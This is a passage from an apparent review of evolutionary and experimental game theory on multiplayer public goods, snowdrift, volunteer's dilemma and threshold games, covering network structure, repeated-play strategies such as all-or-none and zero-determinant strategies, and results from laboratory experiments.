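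Wang and Su found such inequality less helpful in networks of 100 players, where a moderate amount helped cooperation slightly but a large amount hindered it. The two models differ in several ways that could explain the different results. Llabrés and colleagues added up each player's payoffs, so hubs could earn more simply by playing more games. Wang and Su averaged payoffs in these tests and started with a single, randomly placed cooperator.

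### Communities that rarely mix

In *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, Pires and Broom divide a population into M communities of Q members. Members usually stay at home but sometimes visit a neighbouring community, and those in the same place play a game together. When visits are very rare, almost every game involves exactly one whole community. Defectors then win within any mixed community, for the same reason as in a small population that forms a single group. But a community of cooperators earns more than a community of defectors, which favours cooperators when strategies spread between communities.

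The balance between these two processes determines the outcome. Under weak selection, cooperation can evolve in all the public goods games that Pires and Broom consider, including the three discussed here, if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost. Many small communities are better for cooperation than a few large ones. In the limit of very rare visits, the links between communities make no difference.

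That limit matters because earlier studies of the same movement model, with more frequent visits, found weaker prospects for cooperation. The update rule also matters, since some of the model's six rules amplify selection within communities and others amplify replacement between them.

### Where structure helps and where it hurts

The next table brings together the results for large regular networks under weak selection.

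| Game | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No effect: r must exceed n | Helps: r must exceed n²/(n+2), or less with triangles |
| Snowdrift, in pairs | Helps if ρ is below 2/3, hurts above | Helps |
| Threshold, all must contribute | Lowers the critical mass at low cost, raises it at high cost | Same pattern, but more favourable to cooperation |

In all three games, death-birth updating favours cooperation more than pairwise comparison does. Death-birth updating suits cases where someone leaves and the neighbours compete to fill the gap, as plants do for a cleared patch. Pairwise comparison seems more natural for people who keep their place and sometimes copy a more successful neighbour. A conclusion that holds only under death-birth updating is therefore weak evidence about imitation among people.

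Other rules let the whole group influence a player. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) defines five rules for hypergraphs, including two based on comparisons within and between groups. Sheng and colleagues found that cooperation needs a higher benefit if players tend to conform to the majority in their group, and a lower benefit if they prefer the rarer strategy. Conformity hurts a new cooperator because the rest of its group defects.

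### What a simulation has to report

Since these choices can reverse a result, readers need to know the following:

- **Population and group size.** If the population isn't much larger than a group, spite can make defection spread even when r exceeds n.
- **How groups form.** A neighbour-based group and a hyperedge of the same size have different limits. The report should also give the number of links or groups per player, how much it varies, and how common triangles are.
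- **Who plays with whom and who copies whom.** *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* distinguishes an interaction graph from a replacement graph, and the two need not have the same links.
- **Total or average payoffs.** For two large stars with linked hubs and death-birth updating, the critical r is 1.82 with average payoffs and 1 with total payoffs.
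- **The update rule and the strength of selection.** Wang, Li and Szolnoki show a two-player prisoner's dilemma on a grid of 10,000 players. At β = 0.01, one strategy soon takes over, while at β = 0.1 both persist in shifting clusters.
- **The mutation rate.** Without mutation, every finite population eventually loses one of the strategies.
- **The starting point.** Both the number of cooperators and their position matter, especially in games with a critical mass.
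- **The measure of success.** Fixation above the neutral chance, greater abundance in the long run and a stable share of cooperators are different outcomes.
- **When runs stop and how many there are.** Under weak selection, effects are tiny. To distinguish the fixation probability of 0.0985 calculated above from the neutral 0.1 by two standard errors takes about 160,000 runs.

Simulations are still needed where exact methods are too slow or use too much memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that solving for coalescence times exceeds a laptop's memory at around 1,000 players, while the same laptop can simulate a grid of 160,000 players.

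## Repeated play and learning

In the models so far, players cannot respond to what their group did previously. But members of a committee or a village meet repeatedly, and each can make their contribution depend on how many people contributed before.

Models of repeated play usually assume that after each round another one follows with probability δ. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1−δ), so δ = 0.96 means 25 rounds on average. Economists call δ the continuation probability or, if it describes how much players care about the future, the discount factor. If π_t is a player's expected payoff in round t, counting from zero, the long-run payoff is the weighted average

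π = (1−δ) Σ δ^t π_t,

which is on the same scale as the payoff from a single round.

Suppose the five players of the linear game (c = 1, r = 3) all contribute until somebody fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. Someone who keeps contributing earns 2 in every round. Someone who stops earns 2.4 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 2.4(1−δ) per round. Contributing is therefore more profitable if δ is above 1/6, even though it lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 in any single round. But a single mistake ends cooperation for good, and if each player fails to contribute by mistake 5% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 4.4 rounds on average.

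### Reciprocity in a group

In a two-player game, a player who responds to defection by withholding cooperation hurts only the defector. In the linear game with five players, withholding a contribution lowers every co-player's payoff by 0.6, so if one of the four defected, three quarters of the harm falls on people who contributed. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, note how hard it is to decide whom to reciprocate towards in a group.

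One solution is to respond to the number of contributors. In earlier models, "generalized reciprocators" cooperated if at least M group members had done so in the previous round. They did well against unconditional defectors, but they are only a few of the possible strategies. Pinheiro and colleagues let all strategies that respond to the number of contributors compete. Each specifies a first move and a reply to each number of contributors from 0 to n, so there are 2^(n+2) of them, or 128 in groups of five.

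In the model, a population of 100 played the linear game in random groups, with r/n = 0.85, δ = 0.96 and a 5% chance of error in each decision. Players imitated each other by pairwise comparison. Mutations were so rare that each new strategy either took over or disappeared before the next one arose.

### The all-or-none strategy

With groups of two to ten players, the population spent most of its time using strategies close to one that Pinheiro and colleagues call "all-or-none". A player using it cooperates if everyone or no one cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. With two players, this is the strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift.

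The rule works because it quickly restores cooperation after a mistake. If one player defects by accident, everybody defects in the next round. Because that round is unanimous, everybody cooperates in the one after. With a 5% error rate, a group that always follows the rule cooperates about 86% of the time in pairs, 75% in groups of five and 59% in groups of ten. The rule also resists unconditional cooperators. They keep contributing after a mistake, so the group doesn't become unanimous, and the all-or-none players keep defecting while benefiting from those contributions.

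Unconditional defectors are harder to displace. Suppose a very large population contains only all-or-none players, who start by cooperating, and unconditional defectors, and nobody makes mistakes. In a mixed group, the all-or-none players contribute in every second round, because the rounds in between are unanimous defection. They receive the full benefit of cooperation only if all five members follow the rule. Working out the average payoffs gives a critical mass x at which both types do equally well:

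x^(n−1) = (1 − r/n)/(δ(r−1)).

For five players and δ = 0.96, this is 89% at r = 2, 68% at r = 3 and 51% at r = 4. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Pinheiro and colleagues found the same pattern in their finite population, where the barrier also fell as r rose and, when there were many rounds, hardly depended on their number. In their full model, the population can pass through any of the other 126 strategies, so it doesn't have to cross this barrier in one step.

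The results for larger groups depend partly on holding r/n at 0.85, which raises r from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten. If r stayed fixed, conditions would become less favorable to all-or-none as groups grew.

Pinheiro and colleagues tested only the linear game. The next table shows how large δ must be in each of the three running examples so that no player gains by departing from the rule after either a unanimous or a mixed round. It assumes that mistakes are very rare.

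| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | Gain from defecting once | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (r = 3) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Snowdrift (ρ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Threshold (ρ = 0.2, θ = 3) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The snowdrift game has the smallest temptation to defect, but sustaining cooperation in it takes the most patience. This is because all the drivers are supposed to stay in their cars during the punishment round, when any one of them could earn 0.5 at once by digging alone. A driver will wait only if resuming full cooperation is worth enough. In the linear and threshold games, a player gains nothing by contributing alone, so players need no further incentive to carry out the punishment.

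### Zero-determinant strategies

The all-or-none rule succeeds when others use it too. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can control part of the outcome whatever the opponent does. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, extended this to groups and a finite expected number of rounds. A player who uses a zero-determinant strategy fixes a linear relation between their own long-run payoff and the average of their co-players':

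π_others = σπ_own + (1−σ)L.

Here σ is the slope of the relation and L is a baseline payoff. The co-players can still influence how much everyone earns, but they can't change the relation. The name comes from the original derivation, in which a determinant equals zero.

The player needs to remember only the previous round. Let P be the probability that they cooperate next, which can differ for each outcome of that round, and let q_t be the probability that they cooperate in round t. Now take the sum

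(1−δ) Σ δ^t (δq_(t+1) − q_t).

Neighbouring terms cancel, and only −(1−δ)q_0 remains. But q_(t+1) is the average of P over the possible outcomes of round t. Let A be 1 in rounds when the player cooperates and 0 in the others. Whatever the co-players do, the long-run average of

δP − A + (1−δ)q_0

is therefore zero. The player can choose P so that in every outcome this expression equals a positive constant times

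σ × own payoff − co-players' average payoff + (1−σ)L.

The average of this second expression must then also be zero, which is the linear relation above. The only restriction is that every P must lie between 0 and 1, so some relations are impossible.

Four kinds have names:

| Kind | Slope and baseline | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 0 < σ < 1, L = D_0 | Co-players get only a fraction σ of the player's surplus over full defection |
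| Generous | 0 < σ < 1, L = C_(n−1) | The player bears more than an equal share of any shortfall from full cooperation |
| Equalizing | σ = 0 | Co-players average exactly L |
| Fair | σ = 1 | Co-players average the same as the player |

An extortionate player has to start by defecting and a generous one by cooperating. Fair strategies exist only if the game never ends. A player can't react before the first move, so co-players who always defect, or always cooperate, can create a payoff difference in the first round. That difference becomes negligible in an endless game, but it still affects overall payoffs when the expected number of rounds is finite.

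### A case with five players

In the linear game with r = 3 and δ = 0.5 (two rounds on average), Govaert and Cao's formula gives a simple strategy for σ = 0.75. The player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the whole group, including themselves, that cooperated in the last round. If three of the five cooperated, the probability is 60%. The extortionate and generous versions differ only in the first move.

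| Co-players | Defect first: own payoff, others' average | Cooperate first: own payoff, others' average |
|---|---|---|
| All four always cooperate | 2.22, 1.67 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Two always cooperate, two always defect | 1.11, 0.83 | 0.89, 1.17 |
| All four always defect | 0, 0 | −0.22, 0.33 |

In the middle column, the other players' average payoff is always 75% of the player's own. In the last column, it is 75% of the player's own payoff plus 0.5.

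If four players use this rule, they fix the fifth player's long-run average payoff, whatever the fifth does. If the four cooperate first and the fifth always defects, the expected number of contributors falls from 4 to 3.2, then to 2.56, and so on. The defector earns 2.4 in the first round but averages exactly 2 in the long run, the same as from cooperating. If the four defect first, the fifth averages exactly 0, even by contributing every time. Both versions are therefore Nash equilibria when everyone uses them, with average payoffs per player of 2 when they cooperate first and 0 when they defect first.

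Both results hold because the slope σ equals (n−2)/(n−1), which is 0.75 for five players. In the linear game, Govaert and Cao find that extortionate strategies are equilibria at or below that slope and generous ones at or above it. In the snowdrift game, extortion is never an equilibrium, because if everyone extorted, nobody would ever dig, and any driver would do better to clear the road alone.

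### How much one player can control

In the linear game, a player can enforce an extortionate or generous relation with any slope below 1 that satisfies

σ ≥ 1 − n/(r(n−1)).

For five players and r = 3, the limit is 0.58. This is a cooperator's payoff divided by the defector's, 1.4/2.4, when one player always defects and the other four always cooperate. The limit equals this ratio because an extortioner can't get further ahead of players who always cooperate. If r stays at 3, the limit never exceeds two thirds, however large the group. But if r/n stays at 0.6, the limit rises to 0.98 in a group of 100, and extortion becomes almost impossible.

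Relations closer to equality require more expected rounds to enforce. In the same game, a slope of 0.75 requires δ of at least 0.44, or 1.8 expected rounds, while a slope of 0.9 requires δ of at least 0.79, or 4.8 rounds.

In the snowdrift game, an extortioner needs a slope of at least 1 − ρ/(n−1), which is 0.875 for five players and ρ = 0.5. Everyone benefits equally from a cleared road, so the extortioner can get ahead of the others only by digging less. A generous player can enforce any slope between 0 and 1, but a slope of 0.75 now requires a δ of at least 0.8, which means at least five expected rounds.

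The games differ most clearly in whether one player can equalize, that is, hold the co-players' average payoff at a fixed value whatever they do. In the linear game with r = 3, the co-players average between 1.4 and 2 if they always cooperate and between 0 and 0.6 if they always defect, depending on what the remaining player does. These ranges don't overlap, so no player can equalize. Equalizing is possible only if r is below n/(n−2), which is 1.67 here. In the snowdrift game, a player can hold the co-players' average at any level from 0.875 to 0.9, because the average is at least 0.9 when that player digs and at most 0.875 when that player doesn't.

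### What a threshold changes

*Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, 2021) adds a threshold, a minimum number of cooperators, to the public goods and snowdrift games. Its public goods game multiplies contributions by r once the threshold is met, as in the model of hunting lionesses, instead of providing a fixed benefit. In its snowdrift game, the cooperators in a group that misses the threshold share the full cost c.

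The next table gives the lowest enforceable slopes for five players. The last row applies Govaert and Cao's general condition to the threshold game with a fixed benefit.

| Game | Extortionate | Generous | Equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, r = 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Impossible |
| Linear return above θ = 3, r = 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| Snowdrift, ρ = 0.5 | 0.875 | Any above 0 | Possible |
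| Snowdrift with θ = 3, ρ = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.84 | Impossible |
| Fixed benefit, θ = 3, ρ = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Impossible |

Neither of the games that Frieswijk and colleagues studied has equalizing strategies when the threshold θ is strictly between 1 and n, whatever the other parameters. If all the co-players defect, the remaining player can't reach the threshold alone and so can't raise the co-players' payoff. The threshold has no effect on extortion in the snowdrift game, and in the public goods game it affects extortion only if r is below n/(n−θ+1).

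Generous strategies, by contrast, move towards equal payoffs. For the second row of the table, if one co-player always contributes and the other three never do, the group always misses its threshold of three and the co-players average −0.25. A generous player needs a low enough payoff to satisfy the relation, but nobody can lose more than the contribution of 1. With L = 2, the relation −0.25 = −σ + 2(1−σ) gives a slope of 0.75, and any lower slope would require a larger loss. At a threshold of four, the lower limits on the slope rise to 0.83 in the public goods game and 0.92 in the snowdrift game.

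### How noisy learning evolves

Zero-determinant strategies are designed to influence co-players, but a player can also influence them by learning badly, according to *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026). In its model, the same players face one another many times. At each step, one player compares their current payoff with what the other action would have earned, given what the co-players are doing. They switch with the same probability as in pairwise comparison, 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), but players don't copy anyone, so Δ is the gain from switching to the other action.

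Most models give every player the same fixed β. Couto and colleagues instead treat β as each player's own sensitivity to payoffs and let it evolve on a slower time scale, with players who earn more having more offspring. The model deducts nothing from a player's payoff for being more sensitive, so one might expect sensitivity to increase indefinitely.

With two players, it did so in most prisoner's dilemmas. In many snowdrift games it settled at a finite value, 5.58 in one example. In some stag hunts, the population split into low-sensitivity players, who chose almost at random, and high-sensitivity players, who responded to them.

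The snowdrift result comes from a contest over who does the work. In one example, a player earns 0.1 by working while the other doesn't, 1.5 by leaving the work to the other, 1 if both work and 0 if neither does. A player with β = 2 who is working alone stops with probability 0.45 whenever they reconsider. Nobody is then working, so a co-player with β = 16 is likely to take over. The noisy player is now better off and gives up this position with probability only 0.27. *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compares such erratic learning to a commitment device.

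One condition for a finite sensitivity in these games is that a player gains less by working when nobody else does than by not working when someone else does. For two drivers who share the cost, this means b − c < c/2, or ρ > 2/3.

Couto and colleagues then tested groups of three with linear benefits, with diminishing returns and with a threshold. The same three outcomes appeared across these games: unlimited growth, a finite value and a split. In the linear game, only unlimited growth is possible, because the gain from switching never depends on the co-players. Each player cooperates a fraction 1/(1 + e^(βc(1−r/n))) of the time, regardless of the others' errors, and a more sensitive player defects more often and earns more. In the running example with five players, however, average payoffs fall from 1 at β = 0 to 0.80 at β = 1 and 0.04 at β = 10.

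The finite value and the split must therefore come from the other two benefit shapes. The two-player games suggest that diminishing returns should favour a finite value when they create a snowdrift game, and that a threshold should favour a split when it creates a stag hunt. A threshold of two in a group of three combines features of both games, so the benefit shape alone may not determine the outcome.

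These results don't depend on one learning rule. Couto and colleagues found games with a finite sensitivity under each of four other rules, most often when the game had more than one equilibrium. In repeated two-player games where the only strategies were unconditional defection and tit-for-tat, all three outcomes occurred, depending on how players discounted the future.

### Testing an idea on all three games

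Govaert and Cao prove that fair strategies need an endless game, assuming only that cooperation never harms co-players, that defectors earn more than cooperators within mixed groups, and that players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect. The linear, snowdrift and threshold games all meet these conditions. The rule that extortioners must defect in the first round and generous players must cooperate in it also holds for all three games.

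Results about incentives and learning carry over less well from the linear game to the others, because a player's best reply in the linear game doesn't depend on what the other players do. A study that uses only the linear game can't detect an advantage of noisy learning, for example, and will miss the weakness of all-or-none punishment in the multiplayer snowdrift game.

Players in the snowdrift and threshold games can also benefit from taking turns. Five drivers can rotate the job of clearing the road, and five members of a threshold group can rotate so that exactly three contribute each time. Every round is then an equilibrium, so the rotation needs no punishment and works for any δ. In the threshold example, rotation gives each player an average payoff of 0.88 per round, compared with 0.80 when all five contribute. In the linear game, a player would always gain in the current round by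 refusing to take their turn. A fair test of repeated play in the snowdrift and threshold games should therefore include strategies that let players take turns. A rule based only on the number of contributors doesn't allow this.

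## How people play the three games

If people cared only about their own earnings, nobody would contribute in the linear game, and some people would work in the snowdrift game and the volunteer's dilemma. Groups in the threshold game would either succeed fairly often or give up altogether. In experiments with real money, people come closest to these predictions in some threshold games and depart furthest from them in the linear game.

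### The linear game: about half at first, then less

Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, surveyed the early experiments and found that people usually gave 40% to 60% of their tokens in one-round games or the first of several rounds, and less in later rounds. Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021), in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Jennifer Zelmer in which contributions to repeated linear games averaged 37.7%.

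How much people contribute depends strongly on the return. In *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, Shank, Kashima and colleagues recruited 390 Americans online to play 31 rounds in fixed groups of two or five. In each round a player either kept 100 points or contributed them. Players received $2.50 plus roughly $1 to $4 for their points. The last column of the table gives the weight a player would have to put on the others' total earnings, relative to their own, for contributing to be worthwhile.

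| Group size, n | r | r/n | Contributed | Weight on others needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 35% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 16% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 24% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 61% | 0.06 |

The third row is the running example of five players with r = 3, in which selfish players would give nothing, but real players contributed 60% of the time. When r stayed the same, groups of five contributed less than pairs, although the difference at the lower return fell just short of statistical significance. When r/n stayed the same, groups of five contributed more than pairs at the lower return and about as much at the higher one.

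A moderate concern for others would produce most of this pattern. In the running example, a contributor loses 0.4 and the other four gain 2.4 in total, so giving their gains a weight of one sixth is enough to make contributing worthwhile. People contributed about 60% of the time in the three conditions where the required weight is a quarter or less, and 35% of the time or less in the other three, where it is above a half.

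In earlier experiments, the effect of group size depended on what the experimenters held fixed. Isaac and Walker compared groups of 4 and 10 at the same r/n. The larger groups gave more when r/n was 0.3, but size made little difference when it was 0.75. Toshio Yamagishi instead held r fixed in groups of 2 to 501 people and found that contributions fell as groups grew, with most of the drop among groups smaller than ten. Shank and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that found no significant effect of size, which is unsurprising if it pooled both kinds of comparison.

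### Confusion, social preferences and slow learning

Many people are willing to give if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). Their 44 subjects played the four-person fund from the first section once. Each subject made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table of how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The experimenters then drew one member of each group and used that member's table to determine the member's payment, so any entry could cost money. Half of the subjects gave more when the others gave more, and 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose to a certain point, and less beyond it.

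Such a mixture can make contributions decline even if nobody changes their mind about the game. Suppose one member of a group of four never contributes, while the other three each start with 10 tokens and then match the average of their co-players' last contributions. Each of the three gives (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. Their contributions fall by a third every round because the average they match includes the free rider's zero.

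In *What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?*, Wolff asked which outcomes would be stable if people's tables showed what they really want. In the largest of three treatments, 236 people filled in tables for a one-round game in groups of three, with €20 each and a return of 0.5. Wolff computed the equilibria for every group these people could have formed. In 60% of groups, the only equilibrium was for everyone to give nothing. In 38% there was more than one equilibrium, and 21% of groups had both an equilibrium at zero and one in which members gave at least 80% of their money on average. For these groups, social preferences turn the linear game into something like a stag hunt. Wolff therefore finds it surprising that nearly everyone defects by the end of most repeated experiments.

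Some of these contributions may be mistakes. A selfish player can't give less than nothing, so any error they make looks like generosity. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West tested this in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) by having people play with computers, which can't benefit from a contribution. Many people still gave more when the computers gave more, as if they had misunderstood the game.

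A related explanation is that people start with a guess and slowly learn that contributing lowers their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and West found support for this in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013). Players who didn't know that their contributions benefited anyone gave about as much as players who did. When the experimenters made the benefit to others more obvious, contributions fell.

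Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Random errors can't make people choose the worse of two options more than half the time, yet in three of Shank and colleagues' conditions, people who had passed a quiz on the payoffs contributed about 60% of the time over 31 rounds. Groups of five also recovered from bad rounds when the return was high. In the round after a group first had one contributor or none, an average of 1.7 people contributed at r/n = 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.8, compared with only about 0.7 at the two lower returns.

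Wolff invited only people who had already taken part in a public goods experiment and at least four other experiments, and 60% of those in groups of three were still conditional cooperators. Experienced participants are less likely to misread the instructions, although they may still act out of mistaken habit. The most plausible reading is that confusion raises contributions, especially early on, and that much of the rest reflects a willingness to give if others do.

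### Larger groups when the end is uncertain

Even selfish players can sustain cooperation if there is always a chance that the game will continue. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) tested whether group size affects cooperation when the incentive to cooperate stays the same. Their 142 subjects in Düsseldorf played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each game lasted about a minute on average and ended at a random moment, and players could change their action at any time. Subjects earned between €10 and €18.

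In the basic version, each player received 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator 6, whatever the size of the group. In this report's terms, this is an others-only linear game with c = 4 and r = 2, plus a fixed payment of 10. The experiment also included versions with a larger gain for a lone defector or a larger loss for a lone cooperator.

Players who could only cooperate or defect cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, while larger groups didn't. The threat of permanent defection could support cooperation at every group size, so Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the difference to uncertainty about the other players. If each co-player has a 50% chance of starting cooperatively, all eight co-players in a group of nine will do so only 0.4%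 of the time.

Cooperation fell sharply when players could choose intermediate levels of cooperation, although one might have expected them to build trust in small steps. Two-action models may therefore predict behaviour poorly when people can choose how much to give.

### Snowdrift games: people respond to the incentive, but only partly

*Why humans might help strangers* points out that most laboratory studies of cooperation have assumed prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Snowdrift experiments mostly use pairs, and few have tested larger groups whose members share the cost. The prediction that the number of workers hardly changes with group size has therefore not yet been tested well in the laboratory.

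Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020), in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, gave the same 114 people a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game (called hawk-dove in the paper) and a stag hunt. In each game, subjects chose once without knowing the other player's action and once knowing that the other had cooperated. They received £6 plus up to £4.50 for one randomly drawn decision. The predictions below follow from the payoffs in the two-player versions.

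| Game | Prediction for selfish players | Cooperated without knowing the other's choice | Cooperated after the other did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 34% | 46% |
| Snowdrift | 24% | 46% | 36% |
| Stag hunt | 0% or 100%, with a critical mass of 44% | 55% | 90% |

As predicted, people cooperated more in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, but in both games they cooperated more than selfish players would. Other experiments with pairs have also found more cooperation in the snowdrift game.

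The last column shows that when people learned their partner had cooperated, cooperation fell in the snowdrift game and rose to 90% in the stag hunt, as the incentives suggest. It also rose in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the incentive there is to defect. Conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate when others do, therefore seems to work against the incentive in the snowdrift game and with it in the stag hunt.

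The type of game can also change how well a remedy works. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, let people punish each other in the snowdrift game. Severe punishment worked better than mild punishment only when people would hardly ever have cooperated without punishment.

### Volunteer's dilemmas: large groups usually find somebody

The volunteer's dilemma has had more tests with large groups. In its equilibrium, each person volunteers less often as the group grows, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), subjects played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the prediction.

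In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) extended the comparison to about a hundred players. The 648 subjects, in Amsterdam and Valencia, each made a single decision. Each volunteer paid €5 or €8, and every group member received €10 if at least one person volunteered.

| Group size | Cost €5: equilibrium | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: equilibrium | Cost €8: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
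| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The equilibrium is accurate only for groups of three at the lower cost, where 67% had a volunteer, compared with a predicted 65%. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In equilibrium, about half of such groups would have no volunteer at the lower cost, and about 80% would have none at the higher cost. However, there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence for very large groups consists mainly of individual choices.

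The largest low-cost group had about 22 volunteers where one would have been enough. This wasted about €105, but the group still earned far more than it would have in equilibrium. In a 1995 study of 203 people in groups of 2 to 101, Axel Franzen had also found that volunteering didn't fall steadily with group size and was more common than in equilibrium.

Goeree and colleagues explain the success of larger groups with quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people choose the better option more often the greater its advantage, but they sometimes choose the worse one. Suppose that b = 1, c = 0.5 and a player volunteers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the average gain from volunteering and β = 5. The chance that nobody volunteers is then:

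| Group size | Exact equilibrium | Noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 42% | 22% |
| 12 | 47% | 13% |

When choices are noisy, each person still volunteers at least 7.6% of the time, even when somebody else almost certainly will. In a large group, enough people make this "mistake" for the group to succeed.

Noise explains the main result on success but fits Kopányi-Peuker's results on cost less well. If 20% of people in a very large group volunteer at a cost of €5, about 10% should volunteer at €8 with the same level of noise. In groups of 39 and about 100, the higher cost made no significant difference. Some people may volunteer because they want to help or think it is right, without calculating whether the group needs them.

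### Threshold games: which equilibrium do groups reach?

Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, tested every threshold from one to four in groups of four. In the main version, 80 people played eight rounds at each threshold, with new group members in every round. Half paid 4 laboratory dollars to contribute and received 10 if the group succeeded. The others paid 8 and received 20, so the cost-to-benefit ratio was 0.4 for everyone. Each laboratory dollar was worth 4 cents, and participants earned an average of about €23 across the whole study.

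The next table combines the two kinds of player. The success rates are calculations that assume players choose independently at the stated rates.

| Threshold, θ | Unstable share | Stable share | Observed contributions | Success at the stable share | Success at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 26% | 36% | 71% | 83% |
| 2 | 22% | 46% | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| 3 | 54% | 78% | 62% | 79% | 51% |
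| 4 | 74% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 36% |

Contributions rose with the threshold, as the stable shares do, and were above the critical mass in every game that has one. When all four players had to contribute, the rate reached 90% in the second half of the sessions, which would let about two thirds of groups succeed. The replicator equation also predicts that contributions rise when they are above the critical mass. At a threshold of three, however, the contribution rate was well below the stable share, and about half of the groups would have failed.

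Bolle and Spiller compared these results with rules for predicting which equilibrium people choose. Risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of each other, predicts no contributions at any threshold above one, and the data clearly contradict this. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory predicted the results better. In these games, it selects the best of the equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, which is the stable share in the table. Bolle and Spiller estimate that about half of the players followed it in the later rounds and that another 17% nearly always contributed.

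In the model, nobody aimed for the most efficient outcome, where just enough people contribute and the rest keep their money. Players had new partners every round, so they could not agree on who should contribute. But they responded to experience. The odds that a player contributed were about 2.4 times as high if that player had been pivotal in the previous round, even though the new group was unrelated to the old one.

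*A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (Bolle, 2017) added versions in which the cost-to-benefit ratio differed between players, and over 90% of people contributed when the good required everyone's contribution. Bolle's new model assigns 10% to 30% of players to a group that aims for efficiency, while the earlier model assigned none, so the estimated shares of types are less certain than the contribution rates.

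Other all-or-nothing experiments have found less cooperation. Nick Feltovich and colleagues tested groups of two to seven people. Without communication, only 37% to 45% of people contributed, regardless of group size. So the success of Bolle and Spiller's groups doesn't show that people generally choose the better equilibrium of a stag hunt.

### Refunds, communication and moving in turn

In theory, refunds should mainly help cooperation get started. In experiments, Robyn Dawes and colleagues in 1986 and Rose and colleagues in 2002 both found that refunds raise contributions. Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes found in 1999 that refunds also helped groups provide the good, especially when the threshold was high. They found that groups did better when members could give any amount than when they had to give everything or nothing.

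In a 2000 meta-analysis of threshold experiments, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks found that people gave more when the step return was higher. The step return is the value of the good to the whole group divided by the contributions it requires. People similarly give more in the linear game when r/n is higher. Unequal endowments had no clear effect. Kopányi-Peuker notes that the groups in these experiments had at most ten members, so the results may not apply to large campaigns.

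Van de Kragt and colleagues found in 1983 that communication helps players decide who should contribute. Moving one after another can also help. In several experiments, people contributed more often when they could see that the group would fail without them. This supports the idea that being pivotal matters, since these players knew whether they were pivotal rather than having to guess.

### The climate game

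Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed their experiment to resemble the effort to prevent dangerous climate change. Each student in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120. In every round, each player gave €0, €2 or €4 and then saw what each of the others had given. If the group reached the target, its members kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it missed, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts that the money collected by successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

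Ten groups played at each level of risk. The fair share was €2 per round, or half of the endowment.

| Risk of loss | Expected earnings if nobody gives | Earnings if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

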